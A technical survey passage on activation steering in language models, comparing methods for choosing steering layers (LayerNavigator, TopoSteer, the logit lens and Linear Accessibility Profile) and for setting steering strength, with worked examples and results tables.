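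Some of the steering that raised scores also made the text less fluent. On Qwen2.5 32B, steering towards alliance building at the three direction-only layers raised the score from 92.0% to 94.7%, but perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model, rose from 3.8 to 16.8. Steering at the three random layers gave a score of 92.3% and a perplexity of 4.2.

When Nguyen and colleagues added the layers one at a time, the standardized version beat LayerNavigator in four of the ten comparisons with two or three layers and the direction-only version in six. So the ranking of the methods still depended on the model.

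A wider search covered many other topological scores, seven ways of measuring distance and up to five steered layers. The best combination for each model and task matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by four points on average. But no single score or distance was best for every model and task, and each winner was picked after the results were known, so this is an upper bound that a practitioner could not expect to reach.

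### Layers 21–23 or 33–35?

The largest disagreement was over conscientiousness on Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. With three layers to steer, LayerNavigator chose 21–23 and scored 51.58%, while the direction-only version of TopoSteer chose 33–35 and scored 84.86%. The unsteered model scored 69.41%, so steering at LayerNavigator's layers was worse than not steering. The standardized version of TopoSteer also chose 21–23 and got the same score as LayerNavigator, so this result supports the direction-only version rather than the general idea of preferring wider clouds.

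The poor result may come partly from the steering strength. When half the target answers are Yes and half are No, a model that ignores the question scores 50% on average. LayerNavigator's score fell from 61.27% with one steered layer to 52.23% with two and 51.58% with three, which could have happened because the combined push made the model ignore the question. Because the strength stayed at 1, we can't tell from the experiment whether the layers were bad or the push was too strong at reasonable layers.

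The good result may not carry over to free text. For this model, the direction-only version ranked layer 35, the last layer, highest on all six tasks, and steering there alone raised the average score from 64.3% to 71.8%. But a vector added at the last layer passes only through a final rescaling and the output layer, so it shifts the balance between Yes and No in much the same way for every question. That can correct a general bias towards one word or change the model's confidence, but it can't help the model work out the answer to a particular question.

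Evidence from generated text also suggests caution about late layers. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a 28-layer model that handles text, audio and images, towards joy. They used a separate classifier to measure joy in its responses to 30 neutral prompts. Their probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected emotion best at the last layer. Steering at that layer raised the average probability of joy by only 0.02, the same as a random vector. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, although the confidence interval just included zero.

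Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between the best layer for reading and the best region for steering. That figure compares steering the last layer alone with steering four earlier layers together, so part of the gap comes from steering more layers. Comparing single layers gives a ratio of about seven, with a lot of uncertainty.

### The answer-polarity artefact

Yes/no questions give the displacement cloud a structure that has nothing to do with the behaviour. The two members of a pair share the same question and differ only in the answer attached to it. The conscientious answer to "Do you finish what you start?" is Yes, while the conscientious answer to "Do you often miss deadlines?" is No. Each displacement therefore includes the difference between the two words, with a sign that depends on how someone phrased the question:

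δᵢ = ±t + bᵢ

Here t is the part due to the words Yes and No, and bᵢ is the part due to the behaviour. The two signs split the displacements into two groups. On Llama 8B, Nguyen and colleagues found that cutting the longest connection in the tree divided the 700 displacements into the same two groups of 350 at all 32 layers.

With equal numbers of each sign, t cancels out of the average and doesn't affect the steering vector. If 70% of the target answers were Yes, 0.4t would remain, and the vector would partly push the model towards saying Yes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a task where the model labels pairs of statements as "entailment" or "contradiction". The model's failures were concentrated in one class, so a vector built from successes and failures mostly captured a preference for one label.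 The paper proposes balancing the examples by class as one remedy.

Even in a balanced dataset, the split between Yes and No answers can affect the layer scores. Discriminability changes if the Yes/No direction lies partly along the steering vector, because the difference between the words then counts as scatter. In the tree, the gap between the Yes and No groups accounts for only one of 699 connections. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the Yes/No direction for alliance building, TopoSteer's top five layers stayed the same. Removing the direction moved LayerNavigator's ranking closer to TopoSteer's on one task but further away on the others, so the Yes/No split can't be the main reason the two methods disagree.

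A cloud can have a long tree because the model represents the behaviour in two distinct ways. The average displacement then points between them and represents neither. In the TopoSteer simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, such a split cloud could outscore a coherent one when the classes were far apart. They therefore recommend checking the bridge share, which is the longest connection divided by the total length (5/8 in the four-point example). But in the yes/no data, the longest connection joins the Yes and No groups, so the bridge share may reflect the wording and miss a split in the behaviour.

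The wording also affects how well steering works. Tan and colleagues found that models were often easier to steer towards the target answer when it was a particular word or letter, and that this word or letter varied between datasets. Reporting results separately for questions with Yes and No targets would reveal this bias, as well as any vector that simply pushes the model towards the same word every time.

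### How far to trust a single score

All these scores describe the unsteered model, and describing its activations well doesn't guarantee control over its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions within a layer for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best steered towards it. This result weakens the assumption that whatever makes a concept easy to detect also makes it easy to change, though the study did not compare ways of choosing layers.

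A single score may still pick a layer close to the best one most of the time. In Le and Le's tests with difference-in-means vectors, LayerNavigator's choice was within two layers of the best in eight of nine cases, but 23 layers away in the other. Even ordinary misses can lose much of the benefit of steering. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, report results for six traits on Llama 3 8B that average 77.6% without steering and 81.2% at LayerNavigator's single layer. The best single layer for each trait, which they chose using the correct answers to the test questions, averaged 85.3%. LayerNavigator captured a little under half of the gain possible with a single layer.

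Agreement between scores is not a sufficient check either. For conscientiousness on Qwen2.5 3B, discriminability alone, LayerNavigator and the standardized version of TopoSteer all chose layers 21–23, and all did worse than no steering. It is better to compute several scores from the same stored activations and test every layer or set of layers that any of them ranks first. Here, the four methods would have produced two sets to test. For yes/no questions, each test needs only one steered forward pass per question, and comparing the results with the unsteered model would have ruled out layers 21–23 at a strength of 1.

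## What can a reading through the model's output layer predict?

The logit lens, unlike the geometric scores, relates a layer's activations to the words the model might produce next. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa uses it to predict where difference-in-means vectors will work. When the target is a single known token, the method is good at ruling out concepts for which steering will fail. It also picks good layers, though always steering at the second-to-last layer does nearly as well. In free text, the best layers for steering can come well before the concept is detectable with the lens.

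### The Linear Accessibility Profile

A transformer's output layer rescales the final residual stream vector h and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · norm(h)

The residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so a researcher can apply the model's output layer to an earlier layer's vector. This ranks the possible next tokens as if the model had stopped computing at that layer.

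Billa's main measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts whose correct next token ranks first in this reading. For example, the correct next token after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," is "Thursday". For sequences like this one, A_lin was 0.60 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Guessing at random would score almost zero, because the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

Billa measured A_lin for five types of prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations (such as opposites and plurals) and analogies. For all five, it was zero up to layer 15 and later rose steeply. For arithmetic, it was 0.004 at layer 20, 0.545 at layer 22 and 0.686 at layer 23, then fell to 0.573 at the last layer, layer 25. Three larger models showed the same pattern, with nothing readable in the first 70–80% of their layers.

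The full Linear Accessibility Profile (LAP) adds two measures. The probe gap compares A_lin with the accuracy of a small neural network trained to correct the layer's vector before it goes through the output matrix. Perturbation sensitivity, λ, measures how much a small random change at a layer alters the logits. If the trained network can't recover the answer, Billa expects no steering method to work. If the network can recover it but the lens can't, difference-in-means steering should fail, though other methods may succeed. At layer 5, for example, the network recovered 91% of the sequence answers while A_lin was still zero.

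### Why output alignment should predict steering

Let u be the target token's row of the output matrix, and r the number by which the rescaling step divides the residual stream. (The step's learned weights can be folded into u.) At the last layer, the token's logit is u·h / r. Adding a vector d changes it as follows:

change in logit ≈ u·d / r

This holds if d is small enough to leave r nearly unchanged. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector added at an earlier layer is still part of the final sum. The same formula applies to that vector if it also leaves the later layers' outputs unchanged.

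For a difference-in-means vector v, u·v is the average of u·h over prompts with the target answer minus its average over the other prompts. If the lens ranks "Paris" first on most prompts whose answer is Paris, and on few others, then u·v will normally be positive, and adding v will make "Paris" more likely.

The weak point is the assumption that later layers don't react. To include their reaction, we can replace d with J·d, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) gives the effect of a small change at this layer on the final residual stream:

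change in logit ≈ u·J·d / r

The logit lens treats J as the identity matrix, which leaves d unchanged. In an invented example with two coordinates, u = (1, 0), d = (0, 2) and r = 1, the lens predicts no change in the logit because u·d = 0. But if a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, d becomes (1, 2) at the output and the logit rises by 1. A vector can therefore steer the model from a layer where the lens predicts no effect.

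*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a Jacobian lens to correct for differences in how layers represent information. The lens estimates J by averaging over 1,000 prompts. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use a similar average to estimate how steering towards one word shifts the logits of all the others. Their version also includes the effect of steering at one token position on later positions, which the logit lens ignores. Even with J, the formula is a first-order approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the steering strength increases.

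*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) provides a test of the simpler formula. It compares difference-in-means vectors with the output-matrix row for the first token of the target tool's name, scaled to the same length. The row steered better only near the output, while the difference-in-means vectors steered better in the earlier layers where the tools' activations separate. This suggests that direct alignment with the output is not all that matters, since otherwise the row should have steered at least as well at every layer.

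Evidence from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many separate features, also supports this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features steer much better when the tokens they promote through the logit lens match their effect on generated text.

### Which concepts can be steered?

To compare concepts, Billa built 25 controlled families of prompts. Each has two single-token answers, such as "metal" and "wood", and usually about 88 prompts per answer. In each family, Billa took one answer as the target, added the steering vector to prompts with the other answer, and measured how much the target token's probability rose. Up to 24 families had usable results. The table shows the rank correlation between a family's highest A_lin at any layer and its largest steering effect, with the number of families in brackets.

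| Model | All controlled families | Families with peak A_lin above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

Part of the correlation in the middle column is a floor effect. In many families, A_lin and the steering effect are both near zero, and these families alone produce a high correlation even if A_lin can't rank the rest. Without them, the correlation stays high on three models but falls to about 0.5 on Pythia and Gemma, where there are too few families for that value to be statistically significant.

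Billa suggests expecting negligible effects if the peak is below 0.05, and treating steering as viable if it is above 0.1. The Gemma results support the lower threshold better than the upper one. In the eight families that had steering results and a peak below 0.05, the target's probability never rose by more than 0.8 percentage points. Only seven of the 12 families above 0.1 gained at least five points.

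Parity (even or odd) is the clearest failure. Its peak A_lin was 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. When Billa read the steering vector through the output matrix, the target word "odd" ranked below 13,000th. This check takes almost no compute and would have revealed the problem before any steering.

A_lin can be high even if the lens doesn't distinguish the two answers. For example, a lens that ranks "even" first for every number will be right about half the time. None of the controlled families on Gemma reached 0.5, so the overall A_lin can't rule this out for any of them. Reporting A_lin separately for each answer would show whether this happens.

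Gender (he or she) had the highest A_lin on Gemma, 0.50, but Billa describes it as a failure, with a gain of only 1.2 points. Billa attributes this to the target's probability already being about 40% before steering, which left less room for it to rise. However, the appendix lists a gain of 15.1 points, which would make gender one of the better results. Checking the unsteered probability is sensible whichever figure is correct.

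Short vectors may explain some of the other weak results. The parity vector had a length of 13.9, compared with 112.5 for the vector separating Europe from Asia, so a higher strength might have produced a larger effect.

The high correlations also depend on the controlled design. When Billa compared the original five prompt types, which differ in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. A practitioner's concepts will usually differ in these ways too, so an A_lin of 0.4 for one concept and 0.2 for another is weak evidence that the first will steer better.

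### Choosing the layer

Comparing layers for a single concept avoids this problem, since the prompts stay the same. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin gave at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect for four of the five types of prompt. For geography, the last layer had the highest A_lin, but steering there gave only 0.1% of the effect available at layer 22. Its A_lin was only slightly higher, at 0.28 compared with 0.26 at layer 22.

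Billa also ran the comparison without the last layer, which fixed the geography result. The table shows how much the target token's probability rose at the layer each rule chose.

| Prompt type | Prompts with the target answer | Best of 26 layers | Highest A_lin, last layer excluded | Always layer 24 | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 10 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
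| Word transformation | 4 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogy | 3 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 74 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 56 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, would have matched A_lin for three types of prompt and recovered 92% and 79% of the best effect for the other two. Billa gives more prominence to a comparison with the middle layer, a common default, where steering had almost no effect. That comparison shows that steering late helps on these tasks, but not that measuring A_lin does. Two of the successes also used vectors built from only three or four prompts with the target answer, fewer than the ten Billa recommends.

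A_lin and steering effect also both rise towards the end of the model, so almost anything that changes with depth will appear to predict steering. For arithmetic, λ had a rank correlation of −0.99 with steering effect, stronger than A_lin's 0.72. Across all five types and 26 layers, A_lin's correlation was 0.78, which fell to 0.51 after Billa controlled for layer number. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and not significant. The control removes only a straight-line trend, so it can't fully account for a sudden rise in the last quarter of the model.

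LAP's main measure needs one unsteered pass per prompt, about 30 times less computation than testing each layer of a 32-layer model. But the method saves the most where a full layer sweep is already practical. With single-token targets, the sweep also needs no generated text and no judge. For geography on Gemma, steering 508 prompts at 26 layers takes about 13,000 short forward passes, which one GPU can complete quickly.

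### Why probe accuracy is misleading

Many researchers choose a layer by training a probe at each one and steering where the probe is most accurate. Billa trained logistic regression probes, which separate groups with a flat boundary. They were over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma for all five types of prompt, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering at the layer with the most accurate probe produced about 1% of the effect of steering at the best layer for sequences, and 87% for arithmetic.

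Billa's explanation is that a probe with 2,304 coordinates can find a boundary between almost any two groups, whether or not the model uses that boundary to produce its answer. Unequal group sizes may also have inflated the accuracy. Only 10 of the 433 sequences prompts had the target answer, so if the probes separated target prompts from the rest, always answering "not the target" would have scored 98% on that task.

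Other studies find probes unreliable for this purpose, though not always useless. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004 for speaker gender in one speech model but 0.64 for speaker age in another. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer where probes performed close to their best did not change behaviour. The effect was visible for a few layers and then faded, but steering a range of layers made it last through to the output.

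*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) applies an adapted version of LAP to failures on medical questions. A trained probe reached 81.5% accuracy, while the lens-based measure reached 58.6%. Steering did not correct the failures. When read through the output matrix, the steering direction promoted unrelated tokens such as "Knight", which also suggests that it was poorly aligned with the answers.

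### The tuned lens

The logit lens works poorly on early layers, partly because it applies a rescaling step and an output matrix that the model learned for its last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduces the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer to the residual stream before the output matrix. The corrected readings are closer to the model's final predictions. In one example with GPT-Neo 2.7B, the tuned lens produced interpretable readings before layer 21, while the logit lens produced none.

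The tuned lens was a worse guide to steering, even though it gives a better reading. Billa trained one on 100 million tokens and chose the layer where it was most accurate. The table gives the steering effect at that layer as a percentage of the effect at the best layer, with the last layer included.

| Prompt type | Raw lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
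| Sequence | 100% | 47% |
| Word transformation | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The tuned lens shows what a trained translator can recover from a layer, but a steering vector passes through the model's own later layers, not a translator. Billa argues that the raw lens therefore measures what steering uses. This is only approximately true, because the raw lens ignores how the later layers respond to the vector, but few of those layers remain near the output. The Jacobian lens may be a better correction for steering, because it estimates what the later layers do to a small change.

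### Steering effect per unit of collateral change

A steering vector that raises the target's probability may also change the model's answers to unrelated questions. Billa measured this side effect on 50 unrelated prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering. This divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Steering efficiency is the gain in the target's probability divided by this divergence.

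For sequences, efficiency was 1.31 at the layer chosen using A_lin and zero at the middle layer. Across concepts, efficiency and peak A_lin had a rank correlation between 0.63 and 0.65 on three models.

Efficiency, the ratio of gain to divergence, can make a useless vector look good. On Gemma, the Europe-or-Asia vector scored 3.3, with a gain of 19.8 points and a divergence of 0.059. The parity vector scored 3.4 with a gain of only 0.6 points, because its divergence was tiny. Efficiency is useful only alongside the size of the gain. Divergence depended mostly on the vector's length, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so length alone gives an early warning of side effects.

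Sadeghi and Becker avoid the problem by comparing directions at strengths that disturb neutral text equally. At these strengths, the direction that worked best as a probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference-in-means vector.

### Single tokens and free text

A_lin requires one correct next token for each prompt. Hundia and colleagues point out that behaviours such as sycophancy and corrigibility have no such token. A sycophantic answer and an honest one may both begin with "I" or "That", and the difference may appear only several sentences later.

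Billa proposes three extensions. The simplest scores only the first token of a longer answer, such as "Par" for "Paris, France". But different answers can share a first token, as four tools did in the tool-calling experiment, so their first-token output rows were identical. The second adds up the probabilities of all tokens that fit the concept. That could work for joy, but it is hard to list the words that make an answer sycophantic. The third computes A_lin at every step of a target response and combines the results. This requires a reference response, even though many different responses could show the same behaviour.

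To go beyond single-token accuracy, Billa tested refusal in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and found a correlation of 0.945 between the layer measure and steering effect. But this measure was how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, which is closer to d′ than to A_lin. The vector worked well from layer 8 of 16, much earlier than A_lin usually rises.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends token-level lenses to phrases such as "black hole". The method proposes phrases from first-token clues, runs the model on each phrase in a fixed prompt, and compares the resulting activations with those at the layer being read. On 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, the best version placed the hidden concept among its top ten readings 54.5% of the time, averaged over five models. With the correct phrase supplied as a candidate, the rate was at least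 80%. Someone choosing a steering layer already knows the concept, so this easier version of the task is the relevant one. The method still requires a concept that a short phrase can name, and a layer that gives a good reading may not be a good layer to steer.

When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni 7B towards emotions, the effect peaked around layer 19, but the target emotion word typically did not enter the lens's top 50 tokens until layer 23. Searching only the layers where the word appeared in the top 50 would have missed the best layers.

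Herbster and colleagues found that the best layers for honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B were around 26 and 29 of 80. They did not measure A_lin, but if it followed the pattern in Billa's models, it would be zero until about layer 56. For free-text behaviours, an A_lin of zero is therefore not a reason to exclude a middle layer from the search.

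## How can the strength and the token positions be narrowed without generating text?

Once the layers are narrowed, the remaining choices are how strongly to steer and at which tokens. Measuring the length of the activations puts the strengths for every layer on one scale, and a few forward passes can rule out strengths that overwhelm the model. Neither method finds the best of the remaining strengths. It makes sense to choose the token positions first, because steering all tokens instead of only the last prompt token can break the output at one-seventeenth of the strength or less.

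### Putting strengths on one scale

A strength of 4 has no fixed meaning. It makes the push four times as long as the steering vector, and the effect of that push depends on how long the activation already is. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) combines these quantities in a relative strength:

η = α · ‖v‖ / r

‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and r is the typical length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. For example, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, report activation lengths of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and 188 at layer 24. Suppose that the steering vectors for these layers have lengths of 15 and 30, and that a strength of 2 works at layer 22. The matching strength at layer 24 is then:

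η = 2 × 15 / 75 = 0.40

α = 0.40 × 188 / 30 = 2.5

If the user rescales both vectors to length one, the same pushes need strengths of 30 and 75. Reusing 30 at layer 24 would give a relative strength of only 0.16. Without rescaling, this problem is less visible because the vector in this example grows along with the activations.

Activation lengths have to be measured because their growth with depth varies between models. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model it tested, but the pattern differed even within one model family. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on a short passage from *Moby Dick*, the growth was closer to linear. The lengths can be computed from the activations already stored for building the vector, so measuring them takes no extra runs.

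*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) divides by the length of the current activation at each token, while *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) divides by one length for the whole layer. The two methods nearly agree if lengths vary little within a layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured this variation on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 8.5% of their mean, and across all eight models it was at most 14.6%. These figures cover only the last token of each text, so lengths at other positions may vary more.

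Equal relative strengths don't guarantee equal effects, but they make it possible to search the same short grid at every layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on all three of its models.

### How narrow the usable range can be

In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which steering made its model constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A later experiment was meant to do the same with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Eiffel Tower. The steering vector was a single sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 15, where activations have a length of about 15. At each strength, the steered model answered 50 prompts, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and being fluent.

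The tower began to appear at about half the typical activation length. The other two scores fell abruptly over the same range, and at higher strengths the model wrote strings such as "E E E E". The usable range also depended on the prompt. For "Who are you?", a strength of 8 worked but 11 produced gibberish. For a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, but at 11 the tower clearly appeared. These strengths are 0.53 and 0.73 of the typical activation length, so an increase of 0.2 ruined the response to the first prompt and made the intervention work on the second.

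At the best single strength, the model's average scores on 400 prompts were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero for any response that scores zero on one of them, averaged only 0.44. An unsteered model instructed in its system prompt to mention the tower averaged 1.67.

Half the activation length is a reasonable strength to start a search from, but that figure comes from one feature in one model. Anthropic described strengths of 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed activation. For the Eiffel Tower feature, that would be about 24 to 48, but Llama produced gibberish at almost any strength above 20.

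Adding raises a feature by a fixed amount, while clamping sets it to a fixed value. If the feature is at 3, using a value of 7.5 takes it to 10.5 with adding and to 7.5 with clamping. Clamping helped somewhat, making the tower appear more often without lowering the other scores. Clamping had been less effective than adding on Gemma models in the AxBench benchmark, so the choice probably has to be tested for each model.

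The experiment also included three measurements that need generated text but no judge: how improbable the answer was under the unsteered model, the share of three-word sequences that repeated, and whether the word "eiffel" appeared. Repetition correlated at about −0.9 with both fluency and instruction following, so it is a good filter for over-steering. The word check correlated at only 0.45 with the judge's concept score, partly because an answer can describe the tower without naming it.

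The experiment used Bayesian optimization to tune up to eight features at once, with each strength scaled to its layer's depth. When the harmonic mean was zero and couldn't guide the search, a small signal based on improbability and repetition guided it instead. Steering several features was only marginally better than steering one.

### What the theory predicts as strength rises

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* explains why such a range exists, using a simplified model that stores one vector for each context and turns it directly into next-token probabilities. Assume the model has learned its training data perfectly. Its definitions then imply that steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor:

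P_α(z) ∝ P(z) · exp(α · M(z))

P(z) is the probability of token z without steering. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive examples minus the average after the negative ones, so it is high for tokens typical of the concept.

This example uses an invented vocabulary of three tokens and a nautical steering vector, with M equal to 0 for "the", 1 for "boat" and 2 for "ahoy". The last column gives the KL divergence from the unsteered distribution.

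| Strength | "the" | "boat" | "ahoy" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 3.13 |

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the steered probabilities. That average rises with strength, so "boat" gains probability at first and then loses it to "ahoy", a pattern the paper calls a bump. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. The combined probability of the two nautical tokens follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 0.10 to 0.26, 0.57, 0.87 and 0.97. The best strengths are those at which the concept is already likely but the probability is not yet concentrated on one or two words.

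Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rises with the square of the strength near zero, so doubling a small strength makes the increase about four times as large. Suppose cross-entropy rises by 0.002 at a strength of 0.5. The quadratic rule predicts a rise of 0.05 at a strength of 2.5. One measurement, which takes little compute, can therefore suggest the strength at which quality drops too far. The prediction should be checked with a second measurement at 2.5, because the rule holds only near zero.

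At very high strengths, a real transformer stops behaving like the simplified model. The steering vector becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream, and the model's rescaling steps keep the contributions of later layers bounded. If the vector is present at every position, the output eventually depends only on the vector and not on the prompt, so cross-entropy levels off. Measurements on a million tokens of web text showed both the early curve and the plateau.

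The paper draws a two-step rule from these results. The first step is to find the highest strength before the output clearly degenerates, meaning that a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output hardly depends on the prompt. The second step is to search below that strength for the one that makes the concept most frequent while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit.

The first step needs only forward passes. A researcher can steer several unrelated prompts and discard any strength at which their next-token distributions become nearly identical. Measuring cross-entropy also requires no generated text, but measuring concept frequency usually does. The paper estimated concept frequency from 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. The paper suggests the rule but does not test it against a full sweep, and its theory predicts that the peaks of the bumps move from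 prompt to prompt.

The concept curve can mislead even when it is based on generated text. For the concept "evil" in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of it. Choosing the strength at the first peak would have produced gloomy text rather than evil text.

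### Setting a limit on the next-token change

Another rule tries a list of strengths and takes the largest one whose next-token distribution stays within a set KL divergence of the unsteered one. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, use a version simplified from a 2024 method by Scalena and colleagues. They compute:

KL(P ‖ P_α) = Σ P(z) · ln(P(z) / P_α(z))

For strength 1 in the table, the three terms are 0.178 for "the", −0.072 for "boat" and −0.018 for "ahoy", which add up to 0.088. With a limit of 0.6, the rule picks strength 2, where the divergence is 0.53. Lowering the limit to 0.5 makes it pick strength 1, which reduces the chance of a nautical word from 57% to 26%. The limit still needs tuning, but it is easier to reuse across layers than a strength.

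The chosen strength also depends on the direction of the divergence. If P_α comes first in the formula, the values at strengths 1 and 2 become 0.12 and 0.92, so a limit of 0.6 now gives strength 1. This version more heavily penalizes raising the probability of words that were very unlikely before steering, which steering often has to do.

The KL limit is related to the cross-entropy budget. For the perfectly trained model in the theory, the rise in cross-entropy equals the average of KL(P ‖ P_α) over all contexts, so applying the limit to one prompt sets a quality budget for that prompt. Neither quantity measures whether the concept appears, and a random vector can also stay within the limit. The rule therefore helps prevent over-steering but can't detect when the steering is too weak.

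Zhao and colleagues applied the rule to agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments. Choosing the strength took about 130 milliseconds, compared with 71 for processing the prompt. They compared complete memory systems, so their results don't isolate the KL limit's contribution. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) replaces the list of candidates with a calculation that uses derivatives of the logits to bound the divergence a push of a given size can cause.

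Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, check each token during generation instead. They accept the steered distribution only if its top token had at least a fraction β of the probability of the unsteered model's top token before steering. In the example, "the" remains the top token at strength 2, so the step passes for any β. At strength 3 the top token is "ahoy", which had 1/90 of the probability of "the" before steering, so the step passes only if β is 0.011 or lower.

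This check ignores any change that leaves the top token in place, so it suits greedy decoding but is a weak safeguard when the model samples. Kang and Kim's intervention scales attention keys rather than adding a vector to the residual stream. When a step fails the check, they halve the number of steered layers and try again. The average score on their instruction-following tests rose from 70.0 to 76.5, and generation slowed by about 16%. They also found that the check improved other steering methods.

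### Predicting the strength a sparse-autoencoder feature needs

Khan and colleagues tried to predict how much strength a sparse-autoencoder feature needs, using only the autoencoder's weights. Each feature's decoder direction serves as its steering vector. Their main predictor, neighbour density, is the average cosine similarity between that direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. They expected features with high neighbour density to need less strength, because pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones.

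They defined the necessary strength as the lowest one that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. They tested eight positive strengths from 0.25 to 20, and some features did not reach the threshold at any of them. The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and necessary strength. A negative value means that features with denser neighbourhoods tended to need less strength.

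| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger autoencoder | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
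| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The last column is more relevant in practice than the middle one, which Khan and colleagues emphasize, because nobody knows beforehand which features will reach the threshold. In the last column, only Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 shows a correlation stronger than −0.4. The sign is reversed on Qwen3 8B, so a rule learned on Gemma would rank Qwen's features in the wrong order.

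Density also ranks features without giving a usable strength for each one. A regression on the geometric scores explained almost none of the variation in strength. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with the smaller autoencoder, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Trying those three values on every feature would have worked nearly as well as using the geometric scores.

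A single steered run was less useful than density for estimating the necessary strength. With the larger autoencoder at that layer, the necessary strength had a correlation of −0.34 with the change in refusals at a strength of 1, and −0.44 with density. But the steered run also produces text that the researcher can read. The refusal measure was rough, since the keyword classifier found only 57.5% of the refusals in a check of 160 responses.

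Steering at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B failed because it made too much of the text incoherent. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the longer activations there, which they say made the same grid of strengths apply 2.5 times more force. But in their formula, h + αv, longer activations would make the added vector smaller relative to the activation. Their explanation works only if their code multiplies each strength by the activation length, and even then the vector's relative size would be the same at both layers.

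### Which token positions to steer

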